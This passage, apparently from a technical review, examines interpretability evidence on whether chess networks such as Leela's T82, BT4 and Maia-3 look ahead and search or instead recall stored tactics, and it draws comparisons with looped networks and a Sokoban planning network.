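Jenner and colleagues posted the preprint on 2 June 2024 and later presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The results above are the same in both versions, but Jenner and colleagues called them "an existence proof of learned look-ahead" in the preprint and "clear evidence" of it in the conference version. The newer wording suits the experiments better, since they support an interpretation of the network but do not prove it.

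The two versions also give different reasons for using only solved puzzles. According to the preprint, there is no reason to expect T82 to represent the best line in a puzzle that it fails. The conference version says only that it would be unclear which line to look for. The revised reason is better, because Sandmann and colleagues later found that T82 represents the best line in many of the puzzles it fails.

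The main addition is an appendix on the value head, where the team measured damage by the drop in T82's predicted log odds of winning. The results largely match those for the policy head. Disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.49, which would reduce a predicted 80% chance of winning to about 71%. The only new finding was that another head, L14H3, is also very important for the prediction.

Damaging the information about the third move lowers T82's estimated chance of winning and makes it less likely to play the right first move. Either a search or a familiar winning pattern could produce this link between move and forecast. The team thinks the policy and value results agree because the two heads share most of the network. If so, the value results in the appendix don't independently confirm the policy results.

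### Limits of the experiments

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, chose unusually complex positions, and do not know how T82 combines look-ahead with simpler heuristics in other positions. They also lack a precise description of the algorithm, and note that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. Their error margins are small because they used many puzzles, but cover only statistical error. They warn that unknown systematic errors could be far larger.

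The effects are also uneven. Jenner told Filan that they are often large where they occur, with a move's probability falling from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show practically none. The team examined some of those puzzles by hand and could explain many of them, though Jenner accepted that the explanations might not convince a reader. He guesses that T82 always looks ahead to some extent, but that in many positions simpler heuristics already determine the move, so interfering with the look-ahead changes nothing. This is plausible, but someone who believes in look-ahead could use it to dismiss any puzzle where the tests fail.

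The team relies on agreement between three lines of evidence. These are not fully independent, because they use the same puzzles and the probe's design comes from L12H12, but they have different weaknesses. The probe tests directly for the third move but cannot show that T82 uses it. The interventions show that T82 uses something on the relevant squares, though linking that to the third move requires interpretation. A heuristic that uses only the current position would have to account for both results, and nobody has proposed one that does.

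The make-up of the puzzle set is the more serious limit on deciding between search and recall. The first two moves land on different squares in only 17% of the puzzles, or about 3,800. Most of the effects appear in these puzzles too, but more weakly, so they are not confined to tactics in which the opponent captures the piece that just moved. The weaker effects could mean that one general mechanism matters less in these positions, or that T82 handles them with different components.

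## Testing whether the mechanism is general or tied to certain tactics

If T82 uses a general procedure rather than stored tactics, mostly the same components should matter in every kind of puzzle. Cruz divided Jenner and colleagues' puzzles into groups and repeated the measurements on each.

### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

Cruz labels a line by the squares its moves land on. The first square gets the digit 1, and each new square gets the next digit. A move to a square already used repeats that square's digit. In the g6 puzzle, the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn captures it there (1) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the digits are 112. A prefix shows whether the line contains checkmate (M) or not (N). The g6 line does, so its full label is M112.

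Cruz found that T82 depends on different heads in different groups of three-move puzzles:

| Set | What happens | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player recaptures on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player's next move lands elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 122 | The opponent replies on another square, and the player captures the piece that has just arrived there | None stands out |
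| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stands out |

The labels don't depend on which pieces move, where they start or where on the board the moves take place. Cruz tested whether the starting squares mattered by splitting set 112 into smaller groups according to which starting squares coincide with other squares in the line. The patching results were about the same in each group.

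The sets are therefore much broader than tactics in the usual sense. Set 112 includes both the g6 mate and a bishop sacrifice that wins a queen on the other side of the board. A head that matters throughout set 112 is used in many different tactics, so it can't be a detector for one memorised combination.

### What changes from set to set

Cruz patched one attention head at a time, as Jenner and colleagues had done. In set 112, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. No other head had as large an effect in any of the three-move sets. L12H12 had a smaller effect in the other three sets.

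The switch to L11H10 and L11H13 in set 111 is weaker evidence for a library of tactics than it looks, because a general procedure would not need L12H12 there either. L12H12 carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, and in set 111 these are the same square. It is unclear what L11H10 and L11H13 do. When Cruz cut their links between the squares of the moves in longer puzzles, it made little difference.

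Sets 122 and 123 are more informative because the first and third moves land on different squares. The third move's target square still matters in both sets, but less than in set 112, and it matters least in set 122. But no single head has a strong effect. T82 might use many heads in every puzzle, or it might rely on a different single head in each one.

Heads can have the same average effects whether they all contribute to every puzzle or each handles different puzzles. Suppose ten heads have a total effect of 1.0 in each puzzle. Each head averages 0.1 if all ten contribute equally to every puzzle, and also if each produces the whole effect in a different tenth of the puzzles. Shared contributions would suit a general mechanism, while a different head for each kind of tactic would suit a library of recalled tactics. Researchers would have to compare the heads' effects puzzle by puzzle to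 distinguish the two.

When no piece is given up on the first target square, most of the effects that Jenner and colleagues measured are weaker but follow the usual pattern. L12H12 is the exception. In these puzzles, removing its link from the third move's target square to the first move's does less damage than removing its other 4,095 links together, whereas in the full set it does more. Removing the other links also does more damage here than in the full set. The team suggests that L12H12 may have a different, less important function in these positions. They also tested whether it sends information to the second move's target square instead, but cutting that link had even less effect.

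The heads that follow the legal moves of knights, bishops and rooks keep their usual pattern in these puzzles, so they look more general than L12H12, whose best-known effect appears mainly when the opponent has just captured a piece.

A head's function can also change with the position, so a head that is important for one tactic may not be used only for that tactic. Monroe and colleagues found an example in their 191-million-parameter chess network, where part of each head's attention depends on a compressed summary of the whole board. In one head, L14H11, this part links squares by many kinds of piece movement early in the game, but mainly by king moves near the end. T82 similarly adjusts every head's attention based on the whole position.

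### Lines that end in checkmate

Cruz also compared lines that end in mate with lines that win something else. Cutting L12H12's link from the third move's target to the first move's does more damage in M112 than in N112. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in five-move puzzles when the line does not end in mate, but it has little effect in three-move puzzles.

L12H17 works much like L12H12. In the five-move sets where it matters most, it carries information almost exclusively from the third move's target square to the first move's. It matters more to T82 than L12H12 does in set 11231, where the fifth move returns to the square of the first. A third head, L13H3, does the same thing more weakly in some other five-move sets. T82 therefore seems to divide one operation among several heads, depending on how the line continues.

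T82's separate heads for mate and for winning material are consistent with either recall or search. They could store two sets of patterns, but a general search could also use separate heads because it has to check the two outcomes differently. To recognise mate, it must establish that the king has no escape and that no piece can block the check or capture the attacker. To recognise that it has won a queen, it must compare the material each side has left.

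In puzzles where the best line ends in mate but T82 ranks a different move first, Cruz found that the head L12H12 still attends mainly to the squares of the mating line. Cruz then looked for positions of type 112 in which two different first moves each force mate. None of the roughly four million Lichess puzzles seemed to qualify, so Cruz composed some by hand. In one of them, T82 chose neither mate, although L12H12 attended weakly to the squares of both. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves that T82 had favoured, T82 favoured the mates instead, and L12H12 attended to their squares much more strongly.

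The head's response therefore extends to an arrangement that may never have appeared in T82's training. This is some evidence that the mechanism is general, but each mate could still be a familiar pattern, with only the combination being new. Cruz also composed only a few such positions.

### Breaking a network into features

An attention head can do several jobs at once, so researchers have tried to divide newer chess networks into smaller units called features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable fact about the board. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for BT4, a later Leela network with 15 layers, 32 heads per layer and 1,024 numbers for each square.

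Simply reading those numbers one by one reveals little, because a network can use the same number in several unrelated computations. The team instead trained substitutes that imitate each layer's calculations using only a few active parts at a time. For the part of a layer that processes each square separately, the substitute is called a transcoder:

1. The transcoder receives the same input as the original part of the layer.
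2. It converts this input into 16,384 feature values for the square.
3. It keeps the 30 largest values and sets the rest to zero.
4. It tries to reproduce the original output from those 30 values, and training reduces the error.

Because so few features can be active at once, training tends to produce features that capture recurring patterns. For the attention heads, the team trained a similar substitute called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Each Lorsa feature moves a single number between squares, so researchers can see where the information came from. The team trained both substitutes on 800 million board squares from Lichess games.

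Training does not supply names for the features. The team looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it represented and wrote a rule that could be checked automatically. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. These are some of the results:

| Rule for where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
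|---|---|---|
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Opposing pieces that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
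| The player's rook or queen, when a check will cost the player that piece | 71.5% | 11.6% |

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 squares where the player's queen or rook can give check. With a recall of 75.2%, the feature is active on 752 of them. Those 752 are only 64.5% of the squares where it is active, so it is also active on about 414 squares where no such check exists.

The features for piece movement and defensive coverage fit their rules almost perfectly when active, but most of the tactical features in the table fit less well. Lin and colleagues point out that their test treats a feature as either on or off, so weak activity on an irrelevant square counts as a full error. They attribute low recall to rules that are too broad. For example, the feature for a rook or queen lost to a check misses about 88% of such cases, perhaps because BT4 divides them into narrower types and this feature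 represents only one.

The numbers do not show why recall is low. The network may have many narrow features for one tactic, which would resemble entries in a library of tactics. The decomposition method may instead have split a broad concept into pieces, or a feature may have the wrong label.

Three chess players also rated how consistently the features responded, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which type they were rating. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The features are therefore much easier to interpret than BT4's own neurons, although some have no clear meaning. The substitutes reproduce more than 60% of the variation in the original output in every layer, but they leave a substantial part unexplained in the worst layers.

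Several layers contain almost the same movement feature. Lin and colleagues compared the directions in which three bishop-movement features, from layers 1, 7 and 8, change the network's internal values. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the pairs scored between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. A calculation several moves long would need this kind of repetition, because a later layer would have to apply the bishop's movement to results from earlier layers. However, the repetition might only strengthen a signal about the current board.

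The team also traced which features contribute to the knight move in the g6 puzzle. On g6, BT4 represents the h7 pawn's defense of the square. On h4, a group of features for rook attacks becomes active. An attention feature in layer 14 helps carry information about the rook back to g6. Even if BT4 recalls this tactic, it seems to build the pattern from parts that would be useful in many other tactics. However, this is a single position, and the team chose the labels.

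### Forks and pins in networks that imitate people

Monroe and colleagues applied a related method to Maia-3, which uses the same design as their strong chess network but predicts the moves that people of a given rating would play. They trained a transcoder on the fourth and fifth of Maia-3's eight layers, partly because early checks suggested these were the easiest to interpret. The transcoder produced 8,192 features, many of which correspond to forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot safely move because it shields a more valuable one.

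The team published labels for the first 20 features of each layer to give a roughly unbiased sample. One feature marks an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop. Another marks squares where the player's knight can give check. A third, far more specific, marks a good square for a knight in positions from the Queen's Gambit, a common opening. The team labelled at least six of the 40 "not interpretable".

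These labels are less reliable than those for BT4. Monroe and colleagues based them on the squares where each feature is most active and did not report precision or recall, so a "pin" feature may also respond more weakly to other things. Most of the published labels describe only the current board or a single move, so they show that the network represents familiar tactical ideas, but not how it handles a line of several moves.

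In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) examined how Maia-3 handles forks of the king and queen. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as part of its input, so Litman could raise its level of play without changing any parameters. At every 100-point step from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change in the forking move's raw score.

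One early head, L2H8, contributed to forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks. Its contribution stayed at about 0.5 to 0.75 points of raw score at every rating. Two later heads became much more important for knight forks as the rating rose. At a rating of 2500, they accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads on those forks. Litman suggests that the early head finds pieces worth forking, while the later heads add calculations specific to knights.

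Litman also measured how far the average depth of the computation shifted as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. It moved about 0.86 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by the other pieces. Litman takes this as a sign that Maia-3 organises its knowledge by piece more than by type of move. That would fit a network built from movement-based parts better than one with a single entry for "fork". But the measure is indirect, because the depth can shift by the same amount for two tactics that use different heads.

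It is also unclear how far Maia-3 builds a fork from simpler facts. In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), Litman concluded that it mostly combines "this move gives check" with "this move attacks the queen". But in the later depth measurements, the shift for a complete knight fork (0.86) was larger than the shifts for a check alone and a queen attack alone added together (0.74). This is weak evidence for a dedicated fork feature, because there is no strong reason to expect such shifts to add up.

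### A library of tactics or a set of shared parts

We would expect specialised heads like those in T82 if training had produced a collection of tactical routines. L12H12 is important for sacrifices and mates, L12H17 replaces it in many longer lines without mate, and neither is very important when no piece is sacrificed. A general procedure that treated every line alike would not show these differences.

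A general procedure can still have specialised parts. For example, a hand-written chess program searches even though it has separate rules for how each piece moves and a special test for checkmate. T82's heads behave consistently across sets with similar arrangements of squares, and Cruz argues that this points to general mechanisms.

The movement and coverage features are the best evidence for reusable parts. Lin and colleagues also showed that BT4 uses one of them. They took a position with a mate on h7, where no rook defended that square, and copied the feature for an opposing rook's defence onto it. The probability BT4 gave the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, as if a rook defended h7.

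A network that uses reusable parts could still be recalling tactics. In the exchange *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, p.b. counted patterns as recognition even when they were built on general circuits, so finding more movement features does not answer the objection.

The names researchers give mechanisms can also make them look more like known tactics than they are. Litman at first called one head in a small version of Maia-3 a "fork detector". In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman tested it on a wider range of knight moves and found that it mainly suppresses pointless ones. The head grades knight moves in general by how much they threaten, and forks threaten a lot.

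A similar problem affects one of the BT4 features, which Lin and colleagues call a "checkmate target" for the player's queen or rook. Their rule tests only whether one of those pieces can give check, so the reported precision does not measure whether the feature distinguishes mate from an ordinary check. The catalogue also favours familiar ideas, because people can write rules only for patterns they recognise. Saying that L12H12 moves information "backward in time" can mislead in the other direction, because it makes L12H12 sound like part of a search when we know only that it links two squares.

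To separate the two readings, researchers could train a network on games that include many bishop moves and blocked checks, but never a bishop retreating to block a rook's mate. They could then return to the g6 puzzle with a black bishop on d2 and watch the network's features. If the bishop-movement feature became active on h6 and the knight move lost probability as a result, the network would be combining general parts to evaluate a new line. If the feature became active but the knight move kept its high probability, the network would represent the relevant fact without using it, as p.b. predicts.

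## Measuring how many moves ahead it reaches

If a network is recalling tactics, its look-ahead should end at the usual length of those tactics, while a search should continue until the network has no layers left. Jenner and colleagues measured look-ahead only to the third move. Cruz extended their tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns.

### Puzzles with longer lines

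Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles from the original study for the fifth move, and built a new set of about 2,200 for the seventh from the four million on Lichess. The best line in each new puzzle is exactly seven moves long, and the seventh move lands on a square that none of the player's earlier moves landed on, so an experimenter can interfere with that square separately.

Long puzzles are scarce, so Cruz loosened the filters. The weak comparison network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and Cruz no longer filtered on the probability it gave the opponent's reply. More of these puzzles can probably be solved from simple cues. T82 still had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but there was no such requirement for the fifth or seventh. A puzzle could therefore qualify even if T82 chose the first move based only on the next two. These filters make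 an effect from the seventh move harder to detect.

### Effects at the fifth and seventh moves

Cruz labels longer lines the same way as short ones. In set 11223, the opponent captures the player's piece on the square where it has just landed (1, 1). The player's next piece lands on a second square, where the opponent captures it too (2, 2). The player's third move is to a third square (3).

In most five-move sets, patching the fifth move's target square made T82 less likely to choose the correct first move. The effect was strong in set 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect of widely varying size in most of the seven-move sets. Patching the squares of the opponent's second and fourth moves had no significant direct effect in any set where those squares differed from the player's.

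Cruz also trained probes to read each future move's target square. In set 1123456, where every move after the first capture lands on a new square, accuracy fell steadily for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, the probe was only slightly more accurate than one trained on a network with random parameters. Accuracy rose through the layers and then dropped sharply at the last one, probably because the network only has to output the first move.

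In set 12345, the opponent's fourth move was harder to read than the player's fifth. A search that plays out one board at a time would need the fourth move before it could find the fifth, so this result is weak evidence against such a search. But the filters did not require the fourth move to be forced. If the opponent has several reasonable fourth moves and the player would answer them all the same way, the fifth move is easier to predict than the fourth.

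Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of T82's look-ahead. The method may account for part of that limit. The altered boards used for patching only have to spoil the first move, and a change can do that by breaking the line at the third or fifth move. The information on the seventh move's square may then be nearly the same on the original and altered boards, so patching it would have little effect even if T82 used it.

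A network can also find the right first move without following the line to its end. Lin and colleagues found that BT4, the larger Leela network, solves 70.7% of mates in five, which are nine moves long counting both players' moves.

Since both readings predict weaker effects at greater distances, the differences between puzzle sets are more useful for choosing between them.

### The same order at each depth

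Cruz compared different depths by looking at three consecutive moves at a time: one by the player, the reply, and the player's next move. A, B and C stand for the squares where these moves land. The table shows how much patching the last square of each triple affects the choice of first move, with an example set for each case.

| Pattern | Moves 1-2-3 | Moves 3-4-5 | Moves 5-6-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
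| AAC: the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player's next move lands elsewhere | Strongest (112) | Strongest (11223) | About the same as ABC (1123334) |
| ABC: all three moves land on different squares | Middle (123) | Middle (11234) | About the same as AAC (1123345) |
| ACC: the opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures on that square | Weakest (122) | Weakest (11233) | Weakest (1123344) |

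The order at the fifth move repeats the order at the third, whether the line begins 111, 112 or 123. At the seventh move, ACC is still the weakest, but the other two can no longer be distinguished. The order also does not always hold for earlier moves within longer lines. In three sets that continue past the third move, for example, patching the third move's square has about the same effect whatever the pattern.

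This is the best evidence so far that T82 reuses a step. The importance of the fifth move depends on the form of moves 3 to 5 in the same way that the importance of the third depends on the form of moves 1 to 3. A mechanism that handles three-move sequences the same way wherever they occur would produce this pattern, but there would be no obvious reason for it if T82 stored each five-move tactic separately.

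Reusing fragments would also save much storage. Suppose chess had 1,000 useful three-move fragments, and any fragment could follow any other. A library of whole lines would need a million entries for lines of two fragments and a billion for lines of three. A network that can link fragments would need only the 1,000 fragments and a way to link them. The saving is smaller in practice, because real tactics don't combine so freely and a library could leave out rare combinations, but it still grows as lines get longer.

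Cruz formed the hypothesis after seeing the results for all three depths, so their agreement with it does not confirm a prediction. A simpler mechanism might also produce much of the same order. T82 could mark squares that are tactically important for the player, without recording which turn they belong to, and give more weight to those connected with a capture. The third, fifth and seventh moves would then all look as if the same step had processed them. The probes can distinguish the third move's square from the fifth's, which is evidence against the crudest version of this idea, but they do not show that T82 uses the order of the moves.

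### Whether information travels in a chain

A search that works through a line one turn at a time would evaluate the final position and pass the result back from the seventh move to the fifth, then the third, then the first. In many short puzzles, the head L12H12 links the third move to the first. Cruz traced the routes through this head by setting its weights to zero one at a time.

| Set | Main routes through L12H12 |
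|---|---|
| 11223 | Fifth to first and fifth to third, with a weak link from third to first |
| 11234 | Third to first and fifth to first |
| 12223 | Fifth to third |
| 11233 and 12334 | Third to first |
| 1123334 and 1123456 | Seventh to first, with a small effect |

Most of these routes go directly to the first move. Cruz also reports a direct link from the fifth move to the first in set 11112, but the first and third moves in that set land on the same square, so a direct link would look the same as one that passes through the third move.

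The links from the fifth move to the third could be the first half of a chain, but L12H12 cannot supply the second half. All the heads in a layer run at the same time, on the output of the previous layer, so L12H12 cannot pass on information it has just moved to the third move's square. A head in one of the two remaining layers, 13 and 14, would have to do that.

In set 12223, T82 depends much more on L12H17 than on L12H12. Both heads are in layer 12, so neither can pass on the other's result. Set 11223 is the most promising case for such a relay. Cruz found that in sets of this form, L13H3, one layer later, seems to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's. T82 could therefore pass information from the fifth move to the third in layer 12 and from the third to the first in layer 13. Cruz tested the two heads separately, so we do not know whether L13H3 passes on what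 L12H12 delivers. An experimenter could block L12H12's transfer and check whether L13H3 still contributes as much.

The layers containing the most influential heads make a longer chain less likely. After L12H12, the four heads with the largest effects are L12H17, L13H3, L11H13 and L11H10. The two in layer 11 carry little information between the squares of the line. That leaves only layers 12 and 13, but a chain back from the seventh move needs three links. Many weaker heads might together supply the missing link, and these tests could miss them.

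Direct jumps do not rule out search, because earlier layers could work out the line and L12H12 could then collect the results from several squares at once. A network that recalls a long pattern might also do this, since it has to gather the pattern's conditions in one place. The routes found so far suggest that T82 applies one component to several moves in parallel. A stepwise search would repeat a step on the result of the previous one, and these routes do not show T82 doing that.

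Cruz's rule for L12H12 also has exceptions. In set 12334, the fifth move should have been the main source, but the head mostly carried information from the third. In sets 1112345 and 1234567, it moved information between squares that Cruz could not identify.

### What fifteen layers allow

A layer can use only what earlier layers have already computed, so when one calculation depends on the result of another, the network has to do them in different layers. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* that the depth of any network that runs straight from input to output limits how many steps it can take in sequence.

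Suppose T82 needed four layers to work out which pieces attack which squares, two layers for each future move and one layer to prepare its output. Ten of its 15 layers would be available for future moves, enough for five. These numbers are invented, but if each future move takes a fixed number of layers, T82 can look only a limited number of moves ahead. However general its procedure is, it cannot continue to the twentieth move when a position requires it.

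The limit applies to sequential steps, and a network may cover several moves in one step. For example, adding 32 numbers one after another takes 31 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes only five rounds. A chess network could similarly recognise two short fragments of a line at the same time and join them in a later layer. Stored knowledge would be essential, because the network would have to guess the second fragment before knowing exactly how the first one ends. A network with 15 layers could therefore reach seven moves ahead with or without a step-by-step search.

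A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class that complexity theorists call TC0. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Finding the winner in chess on an n-by-n board can take time that grows exponentially with n, so it is far outside TC0. No fixed number of layers is therefore enough for perfect play on boards of every size.

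This theorem does not directly limit T82, because ordinary chess has only one board size and a large enough table could store every answer. It does explain why theorists treat depth as a separate resource that extra width cannot always replace. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that running the same layers repeatedly, with extra blank space in the input, lets a transformer efficiently solve problems in ways that a fixed-depth one cannot.

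T82 seems to use its full depth. Sandmann and colleagues used the output head to turn the values after each layer into moves, then had the resulting players compete. The estimated rating was 993 after layer 5 and only 1117 after layer 11, but the last three layers raised it to 2268. The output head is trained to read the final layer, so it may miss useful results that earlier layers hold in another form, but these ratings don't suggest that T82 finishes its work early.

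In T82, "depth-extendable" can therefore mean only that one step serves several future moves within the 15 layers, and Cruz's results give some support for that. The term can also mean that additional steps let a network solve problems with longer solutions, if the network can run longer.

### Chess networks that can run for longer

A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) calculates a transformer's effective depth as L × R, where a block of L layers runs R times. A block of five layers run three times has a depth of 15, the same as T82. Running it six times doubles the depth to 30 without retraining or new parameters. T82's depth can't be increased this way because each of its layers has its own parameters and runs once.

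Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this idea on chess in 2021. They trained convolutional networks on 600,000 Lichess puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 harder ones. The correct output was the start and end squares of the best first move, and an answer counted only if both were right. The recurrent networks repeated a block of four layers at least 20 times. The comparison networks were equally deep but had separate parameters for each block.

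The recurrent networks solved more of the hard puzzles than the comparison networks, and they solved still more when run for more repetitions than in training. The team calls the chess gains modest compared with those on its other tasks. For example, a network trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of a set of larger mazes, and five more repetitions raised that to over 70%.

The extra steps did more than let information cross the board. Each convolutional layer can pass information one square in any direction, so seven layers are enough for an eight-by-eight board, and these networks had at least 84. In one example, the network gave every square the same confidence after the first repetition. By the fifteenth, it favoured a queen check and several moves by one rook. It then settled on the rook, and finally on its destination. This could be a comparison of candidate moves, or pattern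 matching that gradually becomes more certain.

The difficulty ratings are a larger problem. A bigger maze needs a longer path, but a chess puzzle can have a high rating because people overlook an unusual quiet move. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that the ratings may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs. Their experiment did not sort puzzles by the length of the line, so it does not show that extra repetitions let the networks look further ahead.

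These early networks also got worse if they ran for too long, a problem known as overthinking. To prevent it, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, gave the repeated block a fresh copy of the problem each time, so the network could not lose track of it. They also trained the network to improve partial solutions taken from a random point in the process, which discouraged it from learning behaviour tied to a particular repetition.

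With these changes, a network trained on 9-by-9 mazes could solve 201-by-201 mazes. In chess, they improved results on harder puzzles by only about 4%, while the accuracy of older networks decayed after about 70 repetitions. This difference would make sense if a maze can be solved by repeating one local rule until the exit is reached, while chess requires a lot of knowledge that more repetitions do not provide.

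Labovich's more recent experiments trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and running sums to find designs that settle on a stable answer that still depends on the problem. The best designs fed the original input back in at each repetition and then rescaled the result. Rescaling improved the best chess result by 4.5 percentage points and the best sudoku result by 13. Labovich still considers it unclear whether looped transformers learn to solve harder problems by running for longer. Stability alone doesn't ensure this, because a network can also settle on a wrong move.

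Sudoku results show why the number of repetitions used in training matters. The puzzle solver in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) was trained with 16 repetitions. It solved 90.3% of its test puzzles with four repetitions and 99.9% with 16. Doubling the repetitions to 32 did not improve accuracy, but there was almost no room for improvement.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that accuracy on very hard sudokus kept improving for longer. It rose from 86.5% after the equivalent of 936 layers to 92.4% after 3,744, then only to 92.74% after 24,960. Networks can thus keep improving their answers for thousands of steps, though the gains shrink quickly. We can't tell from either sudoku result whether the same would happen with lines of chess moves.

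### Sokoban networks and their plans

The clearest example of a learned procedure that improves with time is in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Researchers have concentrated on a recurrent network called a DRC, which learned by trial and error without a search program. It runs the same layers several times before each action and keeps its internal values from one turn to the next.

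Guez and colleagues, who introduced the DRC in 2019, let the network see the first position ten times before it had to move. This raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that such extra steps helped most on levels with longer solutions. On some levels, six extra steps stopped the network from pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Probes for the network's plan also predicted its later actions much better after more steps.

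In these measurements, more steps went with a more accurate internal plan and more success on long problems. In the chess experiments, the extra steps improved success on higher-rated puzzles, but nobody measured whether a plan became longer or more accurate.

Bush and colleagues (2025) used probes to find a representation of the network's plan that affects its actions. Based on how plans developed, they suggested that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism from the network's parameters. Certain internal values mark which way the network will push a box from each square. The convolutional weights extend these paths one square at a time, and the network reuses the same weights at each step. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal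 travels back along it and erases part of the plan, so another route can replace that part.

A stored set of solutions would not explain this well. The researchers can identify the rule that lengthens the plan and the repetitions that apply it. The DRC is therefore a good example of a network with a reusable, extendable step.

The Sokoban result is weaker evidence about what T82 does. A Sokoban path grows from one square to the next, which suits a convolutional network, and there is no opponent. In chess, a single capture can open a line across the whole board, and the opponent chooses every second move. The DRC is also designed to repeat its computation, which T82 would have to learn to do.

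### What remains untested in Leela

Researchers have not yet run the most informative Sokoban test on Leela's policy network, which is to give a network more steps and see whether its plan gets longer. Repeating some of T82's layers would be a crude substitute, and a failure would be hard to interpret because T82 was never trained to work on the output of a repeated layer. A fairer test would be to train a looped network on Leela's data, vary the number of repetitions, and measure both the most distant move that probes can read and the longest lines the network solves.

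Researchers could also test this without loops, by training otherwise similar networks with 8, 15 and 30 layers on the same games. If the networks reuse a step in sequence, the most distant move that affects their choice should be further ahead in deeper networks. If they recall common tactics, that distance should stay close to the usual length of those tactics. Larger networks can also store more patterns, so the shallow networks would need to be wider to match the parameter count of the deep ones.

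Researchers have also not run a strict easy-to-hard test on Leela. Its training games contain long combinations, so it may solve a seven-move line because it trained on similar ones. Researchers could remove positions whose best line is a forced win longer than three moves from the training data, retrain the network, and test it on seven-move lines built from familiar captures and checks. A network that reuses a look-ahead step should solve some of these and represent their later moves, while one that stores whole lines would have nothing to recall beyond the third move.

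## Testing whether alternative lines are compared

A network could follow one line seven moves deep without searching. Suppose White has two candidate moves, X and Y, and Black has two replies to each. The table shows how good White's position will be after the best follow-up, from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win):

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value to White |
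|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so White should play Y. A network that followed only the most attractive line would play X, because X can lead to the 0.9. To find Y, it has to consider both first moves and the replies to each, evaluate the resulting positions, and choose the first move with the better result after Black's best reply. This rule is called minimax because one side maximises the value that the other minimises.

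Leela's external search program compares alternative lines explicitly, using the value and visit count it stores for each move. Sandmann and colleagues describe how it scores checkmates and draws exactly, without consulting the network, and stops early once no other move can overtake the most visited one. T82 keeps no such records in its single forward pass, so researchers have to infer any comparison from its activations.

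Jenner and colleagues first considered probing T82 for future boards, but it was unclear what to look for, because T82 might represent only the most likely future board or a separate board for each possible first move. Minimax needs the second kind of information in some form.

### How many lines T82 could consider

With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 27,000 possible lines of three moves and 30⁷, or about 22 billion, lines of seven. T82 holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers after each layer, which is fewer than two for each three-move line and about one for every 445,000 seven-move lines. Any search inside T82's 15 layers must therefore ignore almost all possible lines.

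A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues suggested that the network might learn something like a beam search, which keeps only a few promising lines at each step. A beam search that kept four lines would examine 30 first moves and then 4 × 30 = 120 continuations at each of the next six moves, or 750 in all. A search that considered two candidates on each of the player's turns and one reply on each of the opponent's would end up with 2⁴ = 16 lines of seven moves.

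Such a search would fail whenever it discarded the one reply that refutes a line. Researchers testing whether T82 compares lines should expect it to compare a handful at most, and the simplest case to test is a comparison of two lines.

### Positions with two roughly equal lines

Cruz looked for three-move puzzles in which T82 hesitates between two first moves, A and B, each with its own continuation. The main conditions were:

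1. T82 gives each first move a probability of at least 30%.
2. After either first move, T82 gives the expected reply at least 70%, and then gives the player's next move at least 70%.
3. One of the two lines is the principal variation, and that line does not end in checkmate.
4. The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.
5. The weak comparison network gives the correct first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply at least 70%.

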